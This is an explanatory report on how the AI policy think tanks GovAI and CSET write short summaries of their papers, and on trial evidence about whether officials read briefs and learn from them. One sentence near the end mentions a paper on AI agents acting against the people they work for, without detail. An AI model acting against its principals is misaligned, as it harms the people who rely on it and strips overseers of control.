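# Plain-language summaries of AI policy research for policymakers

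## What GovAI and CSET publish alongside their papers

A research paper on artificial intelligence (AI) policy can run to fifty pages or more because specialists need the method, evidence and caveats to judge it. Think tanks that want officials to use their research often publish a shorter, plain-language text with the paper, such as a blog post by the authors or a single page of findings. This practice assumes that busy officials will read the short text and come away with a fair picture of what the researchers found.

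The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) both publish plain-language summaries of some, but not all, of their research. GovAI is a non-profit research organisation, about ten years old, which moved its main office from Oxford to London in April 2025 and planned to open a second office in Washington in 2026. Its executive director, Ben Garfinkel, writes in GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) that its mission is to help decision-makers through the transition to a world with advanced AI. These decision-makers include officials in the UK, the EU and the US, as well as the companies that build the most capable AI systems, which GovAI researchers advise on their safety policies.

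CSET is a think tank in Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service in Washington. It was founded in 2019 and studies the security implications of emerging technologies, especially AI but also biotechnology and computer chips. Its researchers write mainly for the US government. CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes testimony to congressional committees, briefings for national security agencies and advice to military leaders. CSET and GovAI are not entirely separate examples, because CSET's interim executive director, Helen Toner, also sits on GovAI's board.

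### The kinds of short version

Here, a "full paper" means the complete research publication, including its methods, evidence and caveats. A "caveat" is a stated limit on a finding, such as an assumption, a margin of uncertainty or a case the finding does not cover. A "short version" is any shorter text that the same organisation publishes to explain the paper's findings to non-specialists.

Short versions come in several forms. A blog summary is a short web article in which a paper's authors give its main findings or argument. A policy brief is a short, non-technical document that sets out the evidence on one policy issue, often with recommendations. A one-pager is a single page of findings that an organisation releases with a report. An explainer is meant to teach non-specialists a technical subject, and may or may not be based on a particular paper.

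CSET has long put the label "Issue Brief" on full-length reports, although elsewhere a "brief" is usually short. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024), for instance, introduces methods for getting AI systems to signal how sure they are of an answer. It is labelled an "Issue Brief" but is a full paper, and CSET released a separate one-pager to go with it. Anyone who counts CSET's issue briefs as summaries will greatly overestimate how much CSET summarises.

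### GovAI's 2025 papers and posts

GovAI lists its 2025 output at the back of its annual report. One list has 28 publications, reports and working papers, and a separate list has eight "other outputs". Only four of those eight are articles in the analysis section of GovAI's website, where it keeps its blog posts. Three of the four correspond to a paper on the longer list. The fourth, on what would make the February 2025 Paris AI summit a success, has no corresponding paper there.

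The economic policy researcher Sam Manning wrote the other four entries, one of them with a co-author. Two appeared in magazines, the Foundation for American Innovation (another think tank) published one, and GovAI filed the last among its own research papers. These may well reach policymakers, but none clearly accompanies a listed paper.

Three out of 28 somewhat understates GovAI's effort. The 28 include two editions of the *International AI Safety Report* and a 44-author study of risks from interacting AI systems. GovAI staff were a few of many contributors to these, so one would not necessarily expect GovAI to summarize them. GovAI also posts paper abstracts on its website, which are summaries of a sort, though authors usually write them for other researchers.

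Still, GovAI does not seem to choose which papers get a post by their importance. Of the five papers it lists as highlights of its year, only the one on infrastructure for AI agents has a post. Another highlight, Luca Righetti's report on AI and bioterrorism, estimates how much a given increase in AI capabilities might raise the annual probability of an epidemic. An official might want that estimate explained, but GovAI's analysis page has nothing on the report.

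The three posts that do have a paper behind them relate to it in different ways.

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) examines proposals to spread the gains from AI beyond the few countries that develop it. The report has eight authors and 54 numbered pages. Its three primary authors, Clare, Manning and Dennis, also summarized it in a blog post of the same title, which is roughly 1,700 words long. GovAI's website gives no date for the post but includes it with work from 2025.

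Clare and colleagues keep almost all of the report's structure in their summary. They give the same three motives for benefit sharing, which are economic growth in poorer countries, technological self-determination, and the geopolitical interests of leading states. They also list the three things that a state or company could share, which are the resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and money. All five challenges remain too. Benefit sharing may be redundant if markets spread AI anyway, or intractable because the parties have little reason to agree to it. It may also increase the risk of misuse, conflict with the strategic aims of leading states, or give powerful countries a means of coercion.

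Clare and colleagues cover the report's recommendations less well. Dennis and colleagues end with three practical steps, which are to start immediately on low-risk measures such as funding digital infrastructure, to set up dedicated forums for negotiation, and to give low- and middle-income countries a place in decisions about AI governance. Clare and colleagues promise "potential next steps" in their introduction and repeat the phrase in their last heading, but the text under it gives only general remarks on why the subject is timely. This is an odd omission for a policymaker audience, since the three steps are the part of the report that recommends action.

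The blog summary also leaves out details, some of which matter. On whether benefit sharing is redundant, both the summary and the report mention that people in more than 150 countries have downloaded freely available models, and that the price of using advanced models is falling. Dennis and colleagues add in the report that moderate use of one leading model cost about $18 a month when they wrote, a small fraction of an average American income but about 9% of monthly GDP per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. The summary omits this comparison, which makes the case that markets will spread the benefits on their own look a little stronger than it does in the report.

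The post also changes the report's emphasis. Limiting the influence of strategic competitors is the last of four geopolitical motives in the report's overview figure, but the post puts countering adversaries' influence first, with competition between the US and China as the example. The post may be aimed at readers in Washington, though this isn't stated.

On 17 February 2025, GovAI published *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a post by the legal scholar Peter Wills. As its title suggests, the post argues that public officials should oversee leading AI companies much as bank supervisors oversee banks. It refers readers to a full article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, for the details of the proposal.

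*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) is about AI agents, which can plan and carry out tasks such as making phone calls or buying goods online. Much safety research tries to improve the agents themselves. Chan and colleagues think this is not enough and propose "agent infrastructure", which consists of technical systems and shared protocols outside the agents that shape how they interact with the world. They compare it to road safety, which depends on traffic lights and roundabouts as well as driver training.

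The paper, which GovAI dates to 17 January 2025, runs to about 108,700 characters. It mostly catalogues nine types of infrastructure, grouped by function. Some attribute an agent's actions to a person or company, some shape its interactions, and some help people report or undo harm. The paper discusses each type's uses, adoption, limitations and open questions. It is mainly for researchers and developers who might build this infrastructure, but it adds that governments and funding bodies might also find its suggestions useful.

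*What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, a post that Chan wrote alone and published on 1 July 2025, takes up that last group. It is about 20,100 characters long, less than a fifth of the paper's length but nearly twice that of the benefit-sharing summary. Chan expects private companies to build most of the infrastructure without help, because customers will prefer agents that they can control and that work smoothly with websites and other agents. Companies have less incentive to build protection against system-wide failures, such as emergency "circuit breakers" that would halt agents the way stock exchanges halt trading. Chan thinks only one gap clearly requires governments to act, by giving access to the systems that verify official identity documents. Elsewhere, they should monitor whether private infrastructure is secure, treats all agents fairly and works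 with rival systems.

Chan keeps the paper's concept and a number of its components, including identification for agents, communication protocols and ways to undo an agent's actions. The post introduces a new arrangement, sorting infrastructure by who has a reason to build it. In a section on limitations, Chan also adds new caveats, conceding that companies may not respond rationally to incentives, that government intervention might itself fail, and that the analysis leaves out places with poor digital access. These caveats apply to the argument about governments and do not replace the limitations that the paper gives for each type of infrastructure.

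It is doubtful that Chan's post counts as a short version of the paper, and GovAI seems not to treat it as one. His GovAI staff profile lists it under "Research Posts", but lists an earlier post on monitoring AI agents under "Paper Summaries". A strict count would therefore leave two summaries for 28 papers. Still, Chan's post may be more useful to an official than a faithful summary, because it answers a question that governments have to decide. But someone who reads only the post won't learn much about most of the nine proposals.

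All three posts open with the same notice that they represent their authors' views, not GovAI's.

### CSET's formats

CSET publishes in more formats. As of August 2026, the publications menu on its website listed reports, a blog, data snapshots, translations and policy.ai, a monthly newsletter on AI and technology policy. Data snapshots are short pieces built around CSET's own datasets, and the translations are mostly of Chinese policy documents. CSET's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) reports more than 80 pieces of analysis for that year, plus dozens of translations.

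Explainers make up a larger share of CSET's publications than of GovAI's. One of CSET's four most widely read pieces in 2024 was an introduction to large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Its researchers also write up technical findings for the web. *Why Improving AI Reliability Metrics May Not Lead to Reliability* has a section headed "Summary of approach and findings", which begins with a problem that a regulator would recognise, namely how to choose laboratory tests that are informative about real-world performance.

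The one-pagers are the closest thing CSET has to a standard companion text. CSET's *Key Takeaways for "Key Concepts in AI Safety"* condenses Rudner and Toner's report on uncertainty and names it in the heading, so readers know where to find the full version. It is unclear whether CSET still makes these sheets in 2026. They do not appear in the August menu or among the formats on CSET's publications page in September, but this is weak evidence because a sheet that belongs to one report might never have been listed as a separate format.

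Every recent report does have a paragraph on that page, but these paragraphs vary a good deal. The one for a September 2026 report on AI in military coalitions gives the main finding, that the chief obstacles are political or bureaucratic. The one for a report on workers for chip factories, published the same month, explains why the subject matters and what the report covers, but gives no finding. An official who skims the page would learn something from the coalition entry without opening the report, but the chip-factory entry would only help them decide whether to open it.

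### GovAI's plans for 2026

GovAI has begun to put more money and staff into this side of its work. Elias Groll joined as Senior Research Editor in January 2026. GovAI also announced that it would update its branding, website and "public communication pipelines" that year so that its research would reach decision-makers and others more effectively. It wanted a larger share of that research to suit US policymakers, and it opened a trial track of its summer fellowship to people with experience in fields such as communications and advocacy.

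In November 2026, GovAI's analysis page listed eleven pieces from 2023, eight from 2024 and four from 2025. The number of posts fell in 2025 even though the research team grew from 11 people to 17 and had what GovAI calls its most productive year for research. The page listed five pieces from 2026, only one more than in 2025, and two of them were from late October and early November. A new editor might well improve the posts, or the papers themselves, before the number of posts increases much.

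## Why think tanks write short versions, and why some doubt they are enough

The most obvious reason to publish a short version is that officials have little time and too few specialists to help them. In his director's note to GovAI's annual report for 2025, Garfinkel writes that decision-makers often lack basic information about AI, such as how much it is raising productivity or whether it makes any form of terrorism easier. They also tend not to know all their options and the trade-offs between them. He thinks the deepest problem is that expertise and staff are "uncomfortably scarce", above all in government. Garfinkel is making the case for GovAI's research and training in general, but it seems safe to infer that the blog posts exist for the same reason. An official who covers AI among several other subjects will probably not read GovAI's full report on benefit sharing, but might read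 the blog summary.

CSET's leaders talk about their readers in much the same way. Dewey Murdick, then CSET's director, told Schneider in *CSET: Breaking the Think Tank Mold* that there is value in showing "busy policymakers" what is likely to happen next. His example was Saif Khan, a former patent attorney who spent several years at CSET researching the machines that make computer chips, a subject that Murdick said makes policymakers' eyes roll back. Khan worked out what information officials could actually use and put his technical findings in those terms. Murdick was describing CSET's research, not its one-pagers, but a good one-pager also requires working out what officials can use, which is harder than cutting a paper to a page.

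Part of the difficulty is how researchers write. In Harvard Kennedy School's *How to keep TLDR syndrome from killing your policy proposal*, Rogers and Brodsky, two of the school's writing experts, say that many busy readers find the work of academics and policy specialists too long to read. Rogers advises a final round of edits solely to make the text easier to read. Such edits would improve a full paper too, so the advice only partly supports writing a separate short version.

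Another reason is that if researchers do not summarise their own paper, a journalist, a lobbyist or a hurried adviser may do it for them and leave out important conditions. In his report on AI and bioterrorism, Righetti estimates that the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, but only if AI enabled many more science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helped them to plan an attack. He adds that all the forecasts are very uncertain and that safeguards could lower the risk a good deal. Someone in a hurry could turn this into "AI makes epidemics seven times more likely", whereas an author who writes the summary can put the conditions next to the number. Neither Garfinkel nor Murdick makes this argument, and its weakness is that authors can also slant a summary to suit the audience they want, as Clare and colleagues may have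 done for readers in Washington.

The full paper offers some protection against this, because a sceptical reader can check the short version against it. Health researchers have a format based on this principle, the "1:3:25" model, with one page of main messages, a three-page summary and a 25-page report. But advice on writing policy briefs often leaves out the link to the full paper. *Guidelines and recommendations for preparing policy briefs from research into policy-making* (Derstroff, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 67 guides that health researchers might use. Of these, 43 call for references, but only nine suggest a link to the full study or the organisation's website. Wills's post for GovAI and CSET's one-pager on uncertainty both name the full paper, which is more than most of these guides recommend.

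### What policymakers say they want

Policymakers speak well of short texts. Diana Arnautu and Christian Dagenais of the University of Montreal reviewed 22 studies from 35 countries in *Use and effectiveness of policy briefs as a knowledge transfer tool* (2021) and found that people generally consider policy briefs useful, credible and easy to understand. Research to Action, a website about putting research to use, reports in its summary that policymakers often use a brief as a starting point for thinking about a policy, and that briefs help discussion.

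The same policymakers want a brief to have plain language, information about their own area and a realistic plan of action. GovAI's benefit-sharing summary lacks such a plan. They also prefer authors with some authority to researchers they have never heard of, and the disclaimer on GovAI's posts may slightly weaken the authority that an institution's name would give the posts.

This evidence covers only what people say they like, and an official can praise policy briefs to an interviewer but leave most of them unopened. The review was also not about AI policy. It found that briefs can help policymakers form an opinion on a new topic but do little to change views they already hold. AI may therefore suit briefs, at least for now. Few officials are likely to have a settled view on infrastructure for AI agents, so a short text could shape their first one. The dispute over whether governments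 should supervise AI companies at all is more familiar, and a summary of Wills's proposal is less likely to change the mind of anyone who has already taken a side.

### Whether a brief can do anything by itself

*A policy brief is a piece of paper* (2012), published by On Think Tanks, a website about how think tanks work, criticises a randomised trial of a brief on nutrition by two development research organisations. It argues that the trial treated the reader as a patient who takes one medicine, when officials hear about a subject from many sources. The title comes from Jeff Knezovich, a writer on research communication, who added that a brief "doesn't DO anything" and so is unlikely to have an impact on its own. The article also blames funders for making the brief look like the end of the job, because their contracts list briefs among the things researchers must deliver. It says an organisation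 that sends out a brief with nothing else has failed at communication.

On Think Tanks added that the trial had cost more than $20,000, enough to employ a good communications expert for a year at a think tank in a developing country. Several people defended the trial, but they didn't defend the idea that briefs work alone. The dispute was mostly about whether anyone needed an experiment to learn that briefs aren't enough. Kirsty Newman, one of the trial's defenders, pointed out that many research projects still aim only for a brief or a seminar, and thought the trial would help persuade the people running them to do more.

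Another of the website's objections was that nutrition is a technical subject on which few readers of the brief had strong feelings, and that the real test would be a question on which people's values conflict, such as a free trade agreement or the privatisation of water. This objection matters more for AI than the others do, because much of AI policy involves such conflicts. For example, whether rich countries should share the gains from AI with poorer ones depends partly on what they owe them, so a clear summary of the evidence will not settle the question.

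Mohan and White (2025), in *Enhancing Policy Impact Through Knowledge Translation*, reach a similar view from their work on systematic reviews, which collect and assess all the research on a question. They hold that research, including policy briefs, rarely changes policy unless someone deliberately connects the people who produce it with the people who decide. They object that briefs run in one direction, with researchers telling officials what to do. A brief on a single study may also give little information about whether the result would hold elsewhere or how the proposal compares with the alternatives. These objections apply quite well to GovAI and CSET, whose short versions usually accompany one paper. They apply only partly to Chan's post on agent infrastructure, because it compares government action with leaving the work to companies.

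The Food Standards Agency, a British regulator, compares ways to communicate evidence in a table titled *Appendix B*. It rates briefs "non-effective" based on the available literature, although it lists ease of understanding among their benefits.

The best reply to these doubts is an example from Mohan and White themselves. In 2015 the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews in social policy, began issuing plain-language summaries of its reviews. The co-chair of its crime and justice group called the summaries "gold dust". Mohan and White explain that he valued them because he used them in his dealings with senior decision-makers, rather than relying on the text alone. This is one man's opinion of his own organisation's product, but it describes a believable use for a short text, as something a researcher can show an official during a conversation.

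Mohan and White prefer more elaborate websites that compare many policies side by side to briefs. One example is a toolkit for schools that rates over 30 approaches by cost, strength of evidence and months of extra learning. They report that more than 70% of secondary schools in England and Wales use it. They also describe a similar toolkit on youth crime, which they helped to build. The head of the fund behind it used it to persuade the Prime Minister's Office to drop a plan for boot camps, so here too a person brought the evidence to policymakers. Similar toolkits would be hard to build for AI policy. The one on youth crime drew on a collection of over 2,000 studies, including more than 200 systematic reviews, while hardly anyone has tried most proposals for governing AI, let alone tested them.

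GovAI and CSET already do much of what these critics recommend. Toner said in ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* (2025) that CSET has always done more than publish. Its staff seek out the relevant policymakers, brief them and work with their teams on legislation. When the Biden administration was considering controls on American investment abroad, CSET asked officials how they would implement them and whether they had the information to do so, which it could not have done through a one-page summary. Toner also said that the subject experts inside government want details and evidence, which suggests that some of CSET's readers use a short version mainly as an introduction to the full paper.

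GovAI, too, can reach people in other ways when it doesn't publish a post. Righetti spoke about forecasting biological risks from AI at a GovAI seminar in London in July 2025, months before his bioterrorism report came out. GovAI staff also talked with US policymakers about the cost of building data centres, which is the subject of another highlighted report that has no post. Several researchers spent part of the year on loan to the British government or the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

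A short version can make such meetings more useful. Research to Action advises researchers to send policymakers a personal email and then a brief before a workshop, and to arrange to meet them afterwards to hear what they thought. An official who has read two pages beforehand can spend the meeting on questions, and can later forward the text to a colleague who missed it.

### Whether AI governance needs advocates more than papers

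Some people in AI governance doubt that even the full papers are enough. Jason Green-Lowe directed the Center for AI Policy, an American group that pressed for laws against catastrophic risks from AI. In *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025), a series of posts, he argues that good ideas have almost no chance of becoming law unless advocates push for them. By his estimate, the field in the US has more than three researchers for each advocate, and he thinks advocates should outnumber researchers. He finds most of the research too abstract to help in politics, and lists "orphaned" proposals that nobody has worked out in detail or taken up. He partly blames funders, who in his view employ too many academic researchers and too few people with political experience.

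Green-Lowe had a stake in the question, as his series opens with an appeal for donations to his own organisation, which has since closed. *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down* (2025) attributes the closure to a mix of causes, including hiring mistakes and funders' preference for research.

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, a co-founder of the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), took up the argument again in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026). "Most likely, no one will read your 50-page paper," he tells researchers. He guesses that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risks from AI. He would like at least as many advocates as researchers. He admits that he has a stake in this too, because CeSIA does the kind of work he wants more of.

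If Segerie is right about the 50-page paper, there seems to be good reason to write a short version, though he also doubts that any single contact with a policymaker achieves much. He cites research by Broockman and Kalla, who found that ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted people's attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, a very small amount. He concludes that a half-hour meeting with a minister's chief of staff will do almost nothing unless other people make the same point later. One blog post presumably does less. But short texts take little effort to write and send again, and a think tank that moved half its researchers into advocacy would still need something to hand out.

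Segerie's own organisation, CeSIA, produces many short texts. In *The invisible side of AI governance* (2026), he says that about 70% of its work consists of private memos and letters, each meant for one policymaker. He recommends finding out what an official is working on that month and sending a short note about it. When CeSIA studied its LinkedIn posts, it found that most of the likes came from people already in its community, and that only direct messages had reached policymakers. If the same is true of GovAI's posts, it matters a lot whether anyone emails them to the right person.

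Private memos also have drawbacks. Outsiders cannot check them, and Segerie concedes that access to a minister's office can disappear after an election. A published summary and the full paper remain available to the next officials. Segerie himself uses one paper, on AI agents that act against the people they work for, in all his presentations to policymakers, and he says in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* that he does not want research to stop.

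CSET in particular could not easily become an advocacy group. Murdick told Schneider that it takes no money from governments or companies, and that it tries to be objective rather than persuade people to take an advocate's position. Officials who came to see it as a campaigner might trust its briefings less. Segerie accepts that this is a real problem and says he feels it himself, but he answers that some organisations can campaign while others keep their access to policymakers.

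Most people on both sides agree that somebody has to take research to officials in person. They disagree about how much a published short version adds, which depends largely on whether policymakers read and understand short versions and whether those versions stay accurate. A summary that nobody opens is no help, even before a meeting, and an official who has read only the summary will repeat its mistakes to a minister.

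## Whether policymakers read short versions and learn from them

A short version affects policy only if an official opens it, understands it, changes a belief because of it, and then makes a different decision. One of these steps can easily happen without the next. For example, an official may find a one-pager clear but not change their mind. Researchers have tested all four outcomes in randomised trials, which assign people by chance to different texts or to none. The trials described here come mostly from health and development policy, and none is about AI.

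### What CSET discloses about its reach

CSET's published figures mostly cover what its staff do. Its 2023 annual report, *CSET at FIVE*, lists more than 300 briefings, eight testimonies and more than 300 media interviews or quotes. It also lists more than 600 "engagements with decision-makers", which seems to be the sum of these three figures. If so, about half of the engagements were with the press.

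The report gives readership figures only for the newsletter, policy.ai, which had more than 11,000 subscribers and over 100,000 views across 15 issues, or about 6,700 views an issue. CSET doesn't say how many of the subscribers work in government. Murdick writes in his opening letter that CSET had begun to experiment with blogs and "reports on a page", but the report gives no readership figures for them.

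CSET's *Letter from the Executive Director* for 2024 mentions CSET's four most widely read pieces, so CSET evidently counts its readers. But CSET's report for 2025, like the 2023 report, includes no readership figures for any report or one-pager, and no test of whether readers understood one.

CSET gives examples of its influence on decisions, such as President Biden's executive order on American investment abroad, which it says reflected some of the policies a CSET report had recommended. But officials might have arrived at those policies without the report, and CSET's staff were talking to them at the time. The example is therefore weak evidence of the report's influence and no evidence of the effect of short versions.

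### Whether policymakers open them

In March 2021, Purtle, Nelson and colleagues emailed 6,509 US state legislators a summary of evidence about child maltreatment and its effects on mental health (*Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data*, 2022). The email linked to a one-page policy brief and offered a consultation with a researcher. Of the legislators, 18.7% viewed the email, 3.2% clicked through to the brief and 0.3% (16 people) asked for a consultation. A second email two weeks later got slightly fewer views and clicks.

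The true figures may be somewhat higher, because some email systems block the invisible image that registers a view, but the great majority of offices probably never saw the brief. When an office did view it, the reader may have been an assistant rather than the policymaker, since Purtle and colleagues could only track offices.

Purtle and colleagues also tested three versions of the email, randomly assigning each state to one of them. When the subject line mentioned the economic cost of maltreatment in the legislator's own state, 22.8% viewed the first email, compared with 18.5% for national data and 14.9% for state data without costs. The gain came entirely from Democrats, and it was no longer statistically significant after accounting for similarities between legislators from the same state. The subject line also made no difference to how many people clicked on the brief. Purtle and colleagues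 advise researchers to put their most important messages in the email itself, which seems right if only one in six people who open an email go on to the one-pager.

Other mailings have done better. *Dissemination of Evidence by Cochrane Public Health Europe in German-Speaking Countries* reports on 15 emails about Cochrane reviews of health research, sent to 1,380 people between 2017 and 2020. In these ordinary mailings, which were not part of a trial, the share of recipients who opened each email ranged from 10.9% to 39.3%, with a median of 26%.

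*Effectively communicating with local policymakers* (Dodson, Parks and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey in which policymakers said they read in detail only 27% of what they receive and never get to 35% of it.

### Whether they understand them

Health researchers have tested "evidence summaries", short documents that report the findings of a systematic review. Petkovic, Welch and colleagues (2018), in *Do evidence summaries increase health policy‐makers' use of evidence from systematic reviews?*, searched more than 10,000 references and found six randomised trials. They concluded that summaries may be easier to understand than complete reviews. They found little or no difference in how much people used the evidence, and mostly little or no difference in what people knew or believed.

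These results are less unfavorable to summaries than they sound. Only two of the six trials compared a summary with a full review or with access to a database of reviews. The other four mainly compared one summary with another, so "little or no difference" often means that two kinds of summary did about equally well. Petkovic and colleagues say the results might have been different if more trials had compared summaries with full reviews.

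One of the two useful comparisons involved 77 health professionals in Kenya who had roles in policy and care for newborns and children. Some received only a full systematic review, some received the review with tables of its findings, and others received a package that put a short summary and a narrative report before the full review. Although 60% of participants found full reviews harder to read than narrative reports, those who received the package did not do clearly better on questions about the content. The estimate for policymakers in the study favoured the package but was too imprecise to be conclusive.

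The Kenyan participants also found full reviews easier to read than the tables of findings, by 51% to 26%. This suggests that cutting a paper down to its numbers can make it harder to follow, which is a reason to keep some explanation in a one-pager.

Two other trials in the review suggest that layout can strongly affect whether readers take in a caveat. One gave 88 members of a medical guideline panel different versions of a table of results. When the table itself stated the period the risks covered, 58% of readers could identify that period, compared with 11% when it was in a footnote. When the table gave the difference between two risks, 95% correctly identified the range in which the true effect might lie, compared with 54% when it gave the two risks separately. In the other trial, with 290 health professionals, guideline developers and researchers, a redesigned table raised the share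 who could work out a difference in risk by 63 percentage points. These readers were more used to statistics than most officials are, so an official might be even more likely to miss a caveat in a footnote.

Dodson and colleagues tested four versions of a policy brief on how local zoning rules can help prevent obesity: a plain brief, one that told a story, one that presented risks with simple figures and pictures, and one that did both. They invited 7,950 local policymakers in the US to take a survey, and 331 finished it. Overall, 87% of respondents agreed that their brief was easy to understand and 77% that it was believable, but only 42% said they were likely to use it.

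The 87% is probably too high. Only about 4% of those invited took part, and they may have been unusually interested in research. Dodson and colleagues also asked whether the brief was easy to understand but didn't test whether people had understood it. Even so, the gap between 87% and 42% suggests that clarity wasn't the main obstacle for these readers. Those who said local data mattered a great deal in choosing what to work on were much more likely to expect to use the brief.

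### Whether they change their beliefs

The nutrition trial that On Think Tanks criticised did measure beliefs. It was a joint project of the Institute of Development Studies (IDS) and the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie), which published a working paper on it in 2012. Masset and colleagues published the results in a journal in 2013. According to an account on the World Bank's website, they emailed 75,000 people on development agencies' mailing lists, and about 1% took part.

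The 807 participants each received one of four texts at random: a policy brief on whether farming projects improve children's nutrition, the same brief with a commentary by the director of a development organisation, the same brief and commentary with the commentary attributed to a research fellow, or a brief on an unrelated subject. The nutrition brief reported that such projects get people to grow and eat more of the foods they promote. It reported no evidence that they affect children's nutritional status, and described the few existing studies as often weak.

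People who had no opinion beforehand tended to form one. Petkovic and colleagues found that the share with a view on the strength of the evidence rose by 20 to 25 percentage points. Existing opinions hardly changed. The average view changed on only one of the four farming projects in the brief, biofortification (growing crops that contain more nutrients). Participants came to see the evidence for it as slightly weaker, and two of the three groups that received the brief also came to see it as less effective. Even this change came from people who had expressed no opinion before.

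Biofortification was also the only project named in the policy implications on the brief's first page, which said that it "can help but is not yet a proven solution". Many readers therefore probably took in little beyond the first page. The sentence included the caveat, and readers became more cautious after reading it, as the research warranted. The result might have been different if the caveat had not appeared until the fourth page.

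About half of the participants had dropped out by the first follow-up survey and 70% by the last one, three months later. Dropout rates were similar across groups, which makes a biased comparison less likely, but those who remained were a small and unusual part of the 75,000.

On Think Tanks objected that it makes little sense to test policy briefs on people who know nothing about the subject, because briefs are meant to inform interested and knowledgeable readers of a course of action. The website argued that uninformed readers will naturally believe what they read, and that those who already know the subject will not change their minds much. This is a fair criticism of anyone who takes the trial as proof that briefs persuade. It is a weaker reason to ignore uninformed readers, because officials often have to deal with subjects that are new to them.

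There is also some evidence that people can change their prior views. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 764 municipal officials in Brazil, most of them mayors. The officials estimated how much an early childhood programme would raise test scores, and some of them then saw the result of a study. On average, officials moved their estimates part of the way towards the study's result, and they moved further when the study was larger. About a quarter did not change their estimates at all.

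These officials received a text far shorter than a one-pager. It gave a single estimate and the study's location and sample size, but no margin of uncertainty. So a very brief text can change an official's estimate, at least for a few minutes, and officials pay attention to some details of method. They also gave up part of an experimental budget, worth about $36 on average, to learn the results. But politicians can revise a guess about test scores more easily than a position they have defended in public.

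Stories did poorly in the obesity trial, although writers often recommend them for reaching busy readers. Of the people who read the plain brief, 58.5% agreed that it gave local governments a strong reason to act, compared with 31.7% of those who read the story. Dodson and colleagues measured what readers thought of the argument but did not test whether anyone changed their mind. In an earlier trial with 291 state-level policymakers, which Petkovic and colleagues include, the results differed between legislators and their staff. Among briefs with statewide data, legislators were more likely to say they would use the data-focused one, while staff preferred the story-focused one.

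A brief's author may matter less than policymakers think. They say they prefer authors with some authority, but the director's commentary in the nutrition trial made no measurable difference. Fillol, McSween-Cadieux and colleagues (2022), in *When the messenger is more important than the message*, tested this more directly with 233 people who worked in or with French-speaking African countries. Everyone read the same brief on containing infectious diseases, but some copies carried the name and logo of an African or Western donor, university or international organisation, while others named no author.

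In the main analysis, neither the type of organisation named on the brief nor its location significantly affected how readers rated the brief's quality or how likely they were to use it. Differences appeared only when Fillol and colleagues looked at each type of organisation separately. Readers rated the brief's quality 3.6 out of 5 when it carried an African university's name and 4.2 when it carried a Western one's, while African donors' names did better than Western donors'. Fewer than 40 people read each version, so these results are only suggestive, and the paper's title claims too much.

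None of the versions came from a think tank. *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* (Scott, Collier and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which US lawmakers trusted university research more than research from think tanks and advocacy groups. If this trust affects how lawmakers read a brief, CSET may gain a little from having Georgetown's name on its work.

### Whether they make different decisions

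Hjort and colleagues also measured what governments did, in an experiment covering 1,818 Brazilian municipalities. At a 2016 convention for mayors, they invited a random selection to a 45-minute session on several trials in which reminder letters to taxpayers had increased tax payments. About 38% of the invited mayors attended, and they received a printed policy brief at the end.

Between 15 and 24 months later, 32% of the municipalities whose mayors had not been invited were sending reminder letters. Attending the session raised the likelihood of sending them by about 10 percentage points. This is a large and lasting effect for a 45-minute session, but nobody can tell how much of it came from the brief, because mayors might have adopted the letters after the talk alone. Hjort and colleagues add that a plain recommendation, without research behind it, might also have worked.

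This fits the view that somebody has to take research to officials in person, but a Canadian trial in the review by Petkovic and colleagues does not. The trial covered 108 public health departments that ran programmes on healthy body weight in children. One group had access to an online database of research. A second group also received seven emails with links to relevant reviews and their summaries. A third group received the emails and the help of a full-time "knowledge broker", whose job was to find research for them and help them use it.

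Departments that received only the emails and the database added between one and two evidence-based policies or programmes on average, while those with a broker added none. The emails worked best in departments that already valued research. This is one trial, and the emails made no significant difference to how much staff said they had considered research in a recent decision. Still, it suggests that adding a broker to well-chosen text does not always help.

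Scott and colleagues tested a much longer campaign during the COVID-19 pandemic. Over about a year, they sent up to 75 emails with short research summaries to 3,034 US state legislators on health committees, and to their staff. Another 1,016 legislators received nothing. Those in the email group published 24% more social media posts about COVID-19 that contained research language, such as references to data or evidence. But they published 31% fewer posts about producing or sharing new research.

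A legislator can use such language without understanding a study or changing a vote. The campaign may have mattered more for starting conversations. Each mailing led, on average, to two substantial exchanges between a researcher and a legislator or staff member, such as a request for a meeting. Two exchanges is a tiny response to one mailing, but 75 mailings would produce about 150.

### How far the results carry over to AI policy

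The findings on layout probably apply best to AI summaries, because readers can miss a footnote on any subject. But AI may be harder to explain than zoning, which local politicians deal with regularly. An official who doesn't know what an AI agent is will need more background than any of these briefs had to give, so the share who find an AI brief easy may be lower than the 87% who found the obesity brief easy.

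Opening rates are likely to vary more. Purtle and colleagues wrote to legislators who hadn't asked to hear from them, whereas CSET's subscribers signed up for its newsletter and some officials know its researchers personally, so these readers are probably more likely to open a one-pager. The 3% click rate for the brief is a better guide to what would happen if GovAI emailed a new post to every member of a legislature.

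The evidence on beliefs is harder to apply. The nutrition brief and most of the evidence summaries drew on systematic reviews, while a GovAI or CSET short version usually covers one paper. Many of these papers make an argument or a forecast, so there may be no sample size for an official to consider. An official can reasonably give such a paper less weight than a large trial.

Most AI proposals are unlikely to see anything like the Brazilian result. Reminder letters are cheap, several trials had tested them, and a mayor could simply start sending them. A government would need new powers and expert staff to supervise AI companies as Wills proposes, and it would have to act without such trials. Narrower advice, such as how an agency should test an AI system before buying it, is closer to the Brazilian case.

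The trials also predate ChatGPT. Dodson and colleagues collected the most recent data in early 2022. An official who has no short version of a paper can now ask an AI system to write one.

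## What short versions leave out

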